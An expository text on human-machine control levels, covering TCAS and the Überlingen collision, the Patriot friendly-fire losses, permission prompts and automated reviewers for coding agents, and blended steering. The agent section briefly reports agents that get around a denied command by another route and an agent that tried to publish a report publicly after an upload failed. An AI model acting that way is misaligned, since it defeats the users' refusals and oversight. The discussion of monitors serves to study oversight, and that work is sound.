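According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the aircraft collision warning systems that manufacturers built in the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines concluded that in busy airspace near airports the systems would produce too many unnecessary alarms for crews to believe them. Their eventual successor had a milder form of the same problem. Pilots did not follow most of its instructions to reverse a climb or descent, and controllers found the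 ones pilots did follow disruptive, so engineers changed the software to issue fewer of them. These observations come from design reviews and airline service, not from experiments that varied the false-alarm rate, so they support the general worry about credibility but do not show how far compliance falls with each additional false alarm.

### Advice: how TCAS works

That successor is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US requires on airliners with more than 30 seats. It works independently of air traffic control and is meant as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS II, the version that recommends manoeuvres, operates at two degrees in turn. It first gives a traffic advisory, the spoken words "traffic, traffic", which is a Warning. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", which is Advice.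 Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The traffic advisory is meant to help them find the other aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory.

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, devices that reply with the aircraft's altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and successive replies give the closing speed. From these TCAS estimates tau, the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

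$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}.$$

Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have a tau of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. TCAS calculates a second tau for the time until both are at the same altitude, and normally both values must fall below a threshold before it issues an advisory. The thresholds depend on altitude:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
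|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | none |
| 1,000 above ground to 2,350 | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s |

The FAA describes these values as a trade-off between necessary protection and unnecessary advisories. Longer thresholds protect more airspace but also trigger advisories for more aircraft that would have passed safely.

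Tau alone fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the two aircraft would be less than 0.6 nautical miles apart before tau fell to 35 seconds. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance and a similar minimum for height. The minimum distance for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude is 1.1 nautical miles.

To choose a resolution advisory, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and calculates how much vertical separation its own aircraft would gain by climbing or descending. Where possible, it selects a direction that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. The calculation assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds.

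If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio. The first to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. One crew then hears "climb" and the other "descend".

FAA safety studies put the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS at less than a tenth of the number without it, although TCAS also causes a few. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so that hazard stays at Manual handling unless a controller sees it. The radio coordination also covers only what the two units recommend, and pilots may do something else, which a controller on the ground may be telling them to do.

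### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, Germany. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

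One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers, so the radar was running in a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He had not been told that the alert was missing and did not know. In this report's terms, he had dropped from Warning to Manual handling. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, which kept him busy at a second screen, on a second radio frequency and with a backup telephone that did not work.

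Controllers in Karlsruhe did get a warning when their conflict alert went off at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. Regulations did not let them instruct aircraft in Zurich's airspace without coordinating with Zurich first, so they had no authority to act on the warning themselves.

| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
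| 21:34:42 | is busy with the Airbus | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | the captain orders a descent | flies level |
| 21:34:56 | finishes his instruction | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | repeats his instruction | acknowledges and keeps descending | is descending |
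| 21:35:10 | turns back to the Airbus | keeps descending | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain obeys |
| 21:35:19 | misses the Boeing's report | does not react to the report | reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | is busy with the Airbus | TCAS: "increase climb"; keeps descending | keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | | collides at 34,890 feet | collides at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the first "climb", a copilot with no official duty on the flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised it again at "increase climb", but nobody took it up. The controller had meanwhile reinforced the captain's choice by repeating the instruction to descend and mentioning traffic at two o'clock, to the right, although the Boeing was on the left. The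 two aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second in the dark, so the crews could not avoid each other by sight.

An audible conflict alert sounded in Zurich at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The Boeing's captain needed 23 seconds to report his descent because the copilot was away from his seat and the frequency was busy. At that time TCAS did not send its advisories to controllers automatically, so the Zurich controller never learned that they conflicted with his instructions.

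TCAS II could already reverse an advisory if the situation changed, for example by telling the Boeing to climb. It did not do so here because a reversal required a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the two aircraft were descending almost side by side. BFU explains that the designers set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews lose trust in TCAS. The threshold trade-off therefore applies to changing advice as well as to deciding when to give it. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, found in a simulation that a modification engineers had already developed would have produced a reversal, and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The FAA records that version 7.1 of the software, published in 2008, added reversals for this kind of vertical chase.

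The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it alone. EUROCONTROL's simulation showed that the first two resolution advisories would have separated the aircraft safely. The controller's instruction came too late to maintain the required separation, but the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its cruising altitude at impact, so it would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

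### Which advice comes first

The rules of the time did not settle whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional instrument, and it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. The procedures of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Boeing's crew had trained in a simulator on a clearer procedure, which was never to manoeuvre against an advisory. The Tupolev's crew had attended a TCAS course but had not practised using the system in a simulator.

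BFU listed the manoeuvre contrary to the TCAS advisory as an immediate cause and the contradictory rules as a systemic one. It also found the captain's decision understandable from his perspective. He had received an urgent instruction from the controller, whose instructions are normally binding, and had begun to obey it before TCAS contradicted it. BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

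EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, opens with an earlier case of the same danger, in which a controller's avoiding instruction was the opposite of a resolution advisory. In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory regardless of any contrary instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now give the advisory precedence over the instruction.

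A usable rule for which adviser takes precedence must also specify when it applies and what each person must do. In aviation, TCAS takes priority over the controller when it issues a resolution advisory, but not when it issues a traffic advisory. Its priority ends with the message "clear of conflict", and the crew then returns to the controller's clearance. Wind shear and ground proximity warnings rank above TCAS. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, requires crews to report immediately any advisory that takes them away from their clearance. All crews need to follow the same rule, because whether a manoeuvre prevents a collision depends on what the other aircraft does.

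Any supervisor with two advisers can face this gap. If one hospital system recommends fluids for a patient's low blood pressure and another recommends withholding them because of a failing heart, the nurse needs to know, before the time budget starts to run, which one to follow or whom to call.

### Whether pilots follow the advice

The rule is clear, but pilots have not reliably followed it. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report on a EUROCONTROL study of radar data covering nine million flight hours. The slides for *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020) explain that the data span 365 days over the core of Europe and that a signal from the aircraft confirmed every resolution advisory. The analysts compared each aircraft's vertical movement with the advisory, allowing a margin of error, and counted an advisory as not followed if the response was too weak.

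Pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with the plain "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that opposite reactions reached 22%.

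Some of the shortfall arises because pilots respond slowly. Drozdowski and Michalski found that compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Twelve seconds is a third of the time available at cruising altitude. EUROCONTROL concedes that the study is poorly suited to determining whether safety suffered. Radar records what an aircraft did but not why, so these figures cannot distinguish distrust of unnecessary advisories from surprise, poor training or the pilot's being able to see the other aircraft.

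Some of the errors come from wording. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "adjust vertical speed" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off", which requires a stronger manoeuvre than necessary but makes its direction clear.

Bainbridge raises a more basic objection to advice of this kind. She argues that if the operator merely passes the computer's instructions on to the controls, a more reliable device could do the same. BFU nearly concedes this when it writes that the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The reason to keep the pilot in the chain is then to handle exceptions, such as an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but doing so also allows the delays and wrong responses seen in the EUROCONTROL data.

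### ACAS X

The FAA has been developing ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, since 2008. TCAS applies fixed rules to a projected path, while ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, uses the probabilities of where the other aircraft may go. FlightGlobal describes its method as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action can lead to several situations with known probabilities. A computer can use this model to look for the best course of action over the whole encounter. ACAS Xa filters out many advisories when the risk is low. This matters for plans to fly aircraft closer together, because TCAS would produce too many unnecessary alerts at that spacing.

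ICAO now accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that ACAS Xa is the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace. EU law lets larger aircraft carry either system and does not require operators to switch. The US business aviation association, NBAA (2024), reported that the FAA revised its guidance for operators in late 2024 to cover both.

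ACAS Xa works with TCAS on other aircraft and gives pilots a familiar display. It should raise the share of advisories worth following. But it remains at Advice, and the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre in the right direction within seconds.

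## Consent and veto: the machine proposes and the human can stop it

Under Consent and Veto, the machine carries out the mitigation itself, and the human only decides whether it may. The two degrees can share the same sensors, software and screen. If the human does nothing, the machine acts under Veto but not under Consent.

The Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, can switch between Consent and Veto. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, which is Consent, the Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, which is Veto, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement.

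### One sequence with two defaults

Suppose a delivery drone is running low on power over a town and its software has picked a car park to land in. The remote supervisor has less than a minute to respond.

| Step | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | the drone selects the car park | the drone selects the car park |
| Display | the site, the remaining power and an "approve" button | the same, with a "stop" button and a countdown |
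| Response window | until the car park is out of reach | a set time, such as 30 seconds |
| Default | the drone flies on | the drone lands |
| Execution | begins when the supervisor approves | begins when the countdown ends |
| Record | who approved, when, and what the screen showed | whether the supervisor responded at all, and what the screen showed |

If the radio link fails under Consent, the drone keeps flying while it waits for approval to land, until its battery runs out. Under Veto, it lands in the proposed car park, even if the supervisor was trying to report that children were playing there. An approval can also arrive too late, so the drone must check that it can still reach the car park before acting on the approval.

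The wording of the log matters under Veto. If a countdown runs out and the entry reads "approved", the entry is false, because the supervisor may have been out of the room. "No objection received" is accurate, and it lets an investigator ask why none came.

### What makes an approval real

A supervisor needs enough time to judge the proposal. ARI, a US policy group, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting engagement. This minimum would rule out the worst arrangements, but five seconds is only enough for someone who is already following the situation. More time does not guarantee a better decision either. A permission prompt on a programmer's screen usually stays open as long as the programmer likes, and most people still click through it.

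The supervisor also needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files, gives the example of a prompt that asks for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A proposal can also hide the alternatives. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people overseeing agents that operate websites, the agent asked for confirmation before placing an order but had already picked one product from several valid ones. One participant wanted to see the top three choices first.

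Even with full information, a second opinion adds little if it goes wrong in the same places as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, uses a formula that also fits a human approver. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the machine errs in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the reviewer misses the error. The share of situations in which an error gets through is

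$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t).$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is positive when the same situations are hard for both. Suppose one situation in ten is hard. In hard situations the machine errs 20% of the time and the supervisor misses 80% of its errors, while in easy ones neither goes wrong. On average the machine errs 2% of the time and the supervisor misses 8%, so multiplying these rates gives 1.6 uncaught errors per thousand situations, but the true figure is 16. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's recommendation before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A supervisor who has time should therefore look at the evidence before the recommendation, but most approval screens present them in the opposite order.

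Judging a proposal also takes skill. Hawley concludes from his work on the Patriot that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Finally, the supervisor must be free to refuse an action, and the machine must not be able to get around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. An agent that may not run a delete command could write a short program that deletes the same files. Blocking only the exact command leaves the hazard in place, so the control has to prevent the files from being deleted by any route.

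### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, is the main reason to doubt that approvals work. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a large experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this coding study, 1,053 paid testers worked in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. Anthropic put the same commands through "auto mode", an automated reviewer that checks each action before it runs, and it blocked 937 (89%).

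Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the human to the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

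People at work may do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own code and could do no harm with a wrong click. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Older experiments had similar results, although they too were simulated tasks in which a mistake did no real harm. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave wrong directions, which the participants could have checked against other evidence. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission, meaning they acted on a wrong recommendation.

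In a 2000 follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants performed better overall, with fewer errors of commission and fewer errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Experience protects people less reliably. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

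People also have trouble noticing that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 users, who could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but did not always recognise them at the time. The screen layout can add to the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, eight participants described switching between panels showing the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions that went by quickly. Their oversight still helped, mostly because they ended the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. This is a sensible use of a veto, but it leaves a lot of work unfinished.

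### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units in total. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles and succeeded.

The first loss was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado also failed to answer the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of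 a power failure that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The crew had a minute to decide but little information to judge with. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. Their system also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. Waiting would therefore probably have helped even if the crew had learned nothing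 new.

Accounts differ on whether this was Consent or Veto. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch the missile, which is Consent. Cummings, citing an Army report on the Patriot in that war, writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. ARI also gives less than ten seconds for the Tornado, but measures from detection to impact. The inquiry's figure of one minute is better for this case because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The Ministry does say that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

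After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. This turned Veto into a makeshift form of Consent, in which returning a launcher to ready served as approval.

On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relates the US Central Command's findings that a second battery and the command centre also took the track for a missile, and that each one's report made the others "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Agreement between several radars of the same type is weak evidence if one disturbance can cause the same error in all of them, which is the covariance problem again.

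The officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor searched for a missile, found none, and hit a Navy F/A-18 instead. According to Central Command, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the officer consented unknowingly, because he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought the evidence at the time was good enough to do so and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considers hindsight.

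The design had made such a mistake likely. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and mistaken identity is more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With so many harmless objects in view, even very rare misclassifications will produce a few false targets, as with the alarms discussed earlier. The board also found that the displays and software were poorly suited to these conditions.

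Crews did not know how often the Patriot misclassified aircraft. Operational tests had revealed the problem, but Hawley found that this never reached operator training. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, adds that knowledge of the Patriot's set-up data was minimal and that sites in different countries did not share reports of anomalies.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by requiring its specific authorisation before a Patriot could fire. This was a clear case of Consent, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, and in Hawley's view the decision took the Patriot out of combat. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

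### Permission prompts for software agents

The same question comes up many times an hour with coding agents, usually with much less at stake. Before changing a file or running a command, the agent shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or no, so each prompt is a Consent. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is not alarming, but users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic treats as practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

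Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy from checking every step to watching and stepping in. In the seven degrees, this is a move from Consent to Override.

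That reading is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of hazards caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and some because they already had what they needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

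Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 147 of 201 respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were 2.76 times those of the other respondents, after adjustment for how much and how long they had used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of seven types of action. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They may see the code as the product and the commands as only a means of producing it, although a command can delete a database. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show why people behave as they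 do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damage, and user review played a part in 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, with some overlap. Since the reports include only cases of damage, they cannot show how often automatic approval goes well.

### Tying approval to reversibility and severity

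Several proposals would reserve Consent for the actions that matter. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate writes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, from writes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final filing. They stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. An agent in a public office could prepare a complete case file by itself and wait for sign-off only before writing to the official record. This staging splits one irreversible step into a long reversible step and a short irreversible one, and the human has to approve only the second.

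They also distinguish a checkpoint, a pause that comes at the same step every time, from escalation, in which the agent decides when to ask. Escalation produces fewer prompts, but it fails when the agent doesn't recognise that it is in trouble, for example because it has mistaken a live database for a test copy.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a deployed platform for scientific computing, lets its agents read anything and edit files in the user's project without asking. They always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise edit its own permission settings. They also need approval for every computing job they submit.

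In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions, instead of 1,000 times. The estimate comes from an AI model that classified actions one at a time, and an irreversible action can look harmless, as a script like `setup.py` shows. Relying on a classifier to decide when to ask therefore adds a source of error.

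A low average should not hide a severe risk. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of possible harm. A single 3 is enough to put the agent in the highest risk tier, even if the other eleven scores are 1s and the average is only 1.17.

Ghanem lists five criteria for how much autonomy to allow: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to attackers. These criteria can conflict. A Patriot launch is severe and irreversible, which favors Consent, but an incoming missile leaves little time to obtain it. Failing to launch can also be irreversible. This conflict usually doesn't arise for software agents, because a deletion can wait until someone has read the prompt. Comparing the degrees numerically is part of choosing one for a particular hazard.

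### When approval becomes a habit

The argument against permission prompts is that each harmless one makes users more likely to click yes out of habit, so frequent prompts provide less protection. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, as does the fact that users turn the prompts off to avoid hundreds of them per session.

The obvious remedy is to ask the human less often. Rules based on reversibility do this while keeping human control over the dangerous actions. Rules that users write are less reliable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, permission to push code to a repository means something different once the repository becomes public.

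Designers can also batch decisions, so that the user approves one plan instead of thirty separate commands. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they read the plans. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, however, so the higher rate does not prove that they catch more hazards. A plan cannot cover what the agent does when a step fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public site instead. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore combines a preview of the plan with a separate confirmation for any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

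The third remedy is to give routine checking to a separate reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. Actions the reviewer approves run without human approval, so they are no longer at the Consent level. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

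The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that the reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The researchers had planted those commands, and Ghanem argues that a reviewer may miss more of an agent's own errors than planted ones if the reviewer and agent share training data or a model family. The 89% figure therefore does not measure how many of Claude's own mistakes the reviewer would catch.

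Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users then make a few important approvals instead of hundreds of trivial ones. The experiment did not test this arrangement, because its testers saw the dangerous command among a series of routine prompts.

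## Blended control: human and machine steer at the same time

Consent and Veto both require time for the human to respond. A car drifting out of its lane may not leave enough time, so some lane-keeping systems use blended control and push on the steering wheel while the driver is also turning it.

Sheridan and Verplank called it sharing control when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control when they do it at different times. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more narrowly, requiring that human and machine perform the task together in a continuous loop of sensing and acting, and that each be able to do it alone under the right conditions. A lane-departure warning falls outside this definition because the machine only supplies information, while the driver decides and steers. So does the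 computer control that keeps some unstable military aircraft flying, because no pilot could do that task alone. The paper uses "shared control" only for this arrangement, not for the whole range from Manual handling to Full autonomy.

### Combining forces or combining commands

The human's and machine's inputs can be combined at the control itself or in software behind it. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, calls these direct and indirect shared control. In direct control, usually haptic shared control, the angle of the steering wheel still determines the angle of the road wheels, and the driver can follow or resist the force of the machine's motor. In indirect control, a computer combines the driver's command with its own and sends the result to the road wheels. The driver may be steering right while the road wheels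 point straight ahead, and may not notice.

The usual mixing rule is the weighted average from earlier, except that $\alpha$ is now the machine's share:

$$u = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)h,$$

where $m$ is the machine's command and $h$ is the human's. Suppose an obstacle stands in the lane and the car must steer at least 8 degrees to either side to miss it. Degrees to the left are positive. If the driver holds the wheel straight, the machine steers 10 degrees left and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the car steers 6 degrees left and hits the obstacle. The machine would need a share of at least 0.8.

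If the driver steers 10 degrees right instead, the two commands cancel out at equal shares, as in the earlier example. The combined command is $20\alpha - 10$ degrees. Because the driver and the machine chose different sides, the car gets past only if one of them has nearly all the authority, which here means a machine share of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

In haptic control, the share depends partly on the driver's muscles. As a simplified model, treat the motor as a spring of stiffness $k$ that pulls the wheel towards $m$, and the driver's arms as a spring of stiffness $s$ that pulls it towards $h$. The wheel settles where the two forces balance:

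$$u = \frac{k\,m + s\,h}{k+s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{k}{k+s}.$$

A driver who tenses both arms increases $s$ and takes a larger share of control without pressing a button. A driver who lets go reduces $s$ to zero and leaves the machine in full control. In a software-mixed system, by contrast, a joystick may spring back to the centre when the operator lets go. The computer then reads a command of zero and mixes it with the machine's command, which weakens the machine's steering. If the operator faints, the machine therefore gets full control in the first design but only partial control in the second.

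Drivers can overlook haptic control too. The forces may be too small to feel when the driver follows the machine's path closely or holds the wheel loosely, so the driver may not know whether the system is on.

### Setting the share by the chance of machine failure

A fixed share makes no allowance for the machine being more reliable at some moments than at others. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, set it from the estimated probability of failure:

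$$\alpha = 1 - P(\text{failure}).$$

They tested the rule on a robot arm that puts a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft production. The robot follows a planned path to where the hole should be. It cannot see whether the hole is really there, but the operator can, through a camera at the end of the arm. The position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 mm. The risk of an unexpected collision therefore grows as the peg comes closer, and the rule becomes

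$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the expected surface and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The machine's share is about 0.98 at 20 mm, 0.84 at 10 mm and 0.5 at the expected surface.

The operator also feels this change through the hand-held control, which pulls towards the machine's path like a spring whose stiffness falls from 75 to 10 newtons per metre as $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 0. Weaker guidance signals that the plan has become less dependable. At first, $\alpha$ flickered near the hole when the two commands were far apart, so Owan and colleagues added a filter with a time constant of 0.08 seconds.

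Working alone, the robot failed more than half the time once the hole was more than 6 mm off to the side. With the operator, it succeeded in all 70 runs, with errors of up to 30 mm, but the average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. One experienced operator did all the runs, and much of the improvement probably came from the camera, which the robot could not use. The rule also needs a good estimate of the failure probability. If engineers overlook a kind of error, the machine keeps a large share of control when it should give it up.

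### Setting the share by danger

Other rules change the share according to how dangerous the situation is. Wang and colleagues describe one by Jiang and Astolfi that divides situations into three zones. In the safe zone, the vehicle responds only to the human. In the dangerous zone, the automatic controller takes over. In the zone between them, a preset formula mixes the human's commands with the controller's.

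*Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) considers automation that still works but has become less reliable, for example because of a steering fault. The software predicts where the car will be in half a second if it follows the machine's faulty command. The closer that position is to the edge of the safe area, the higher the risk score and the lower the limit on the machine's authority. The driver then has to do more of the steering.

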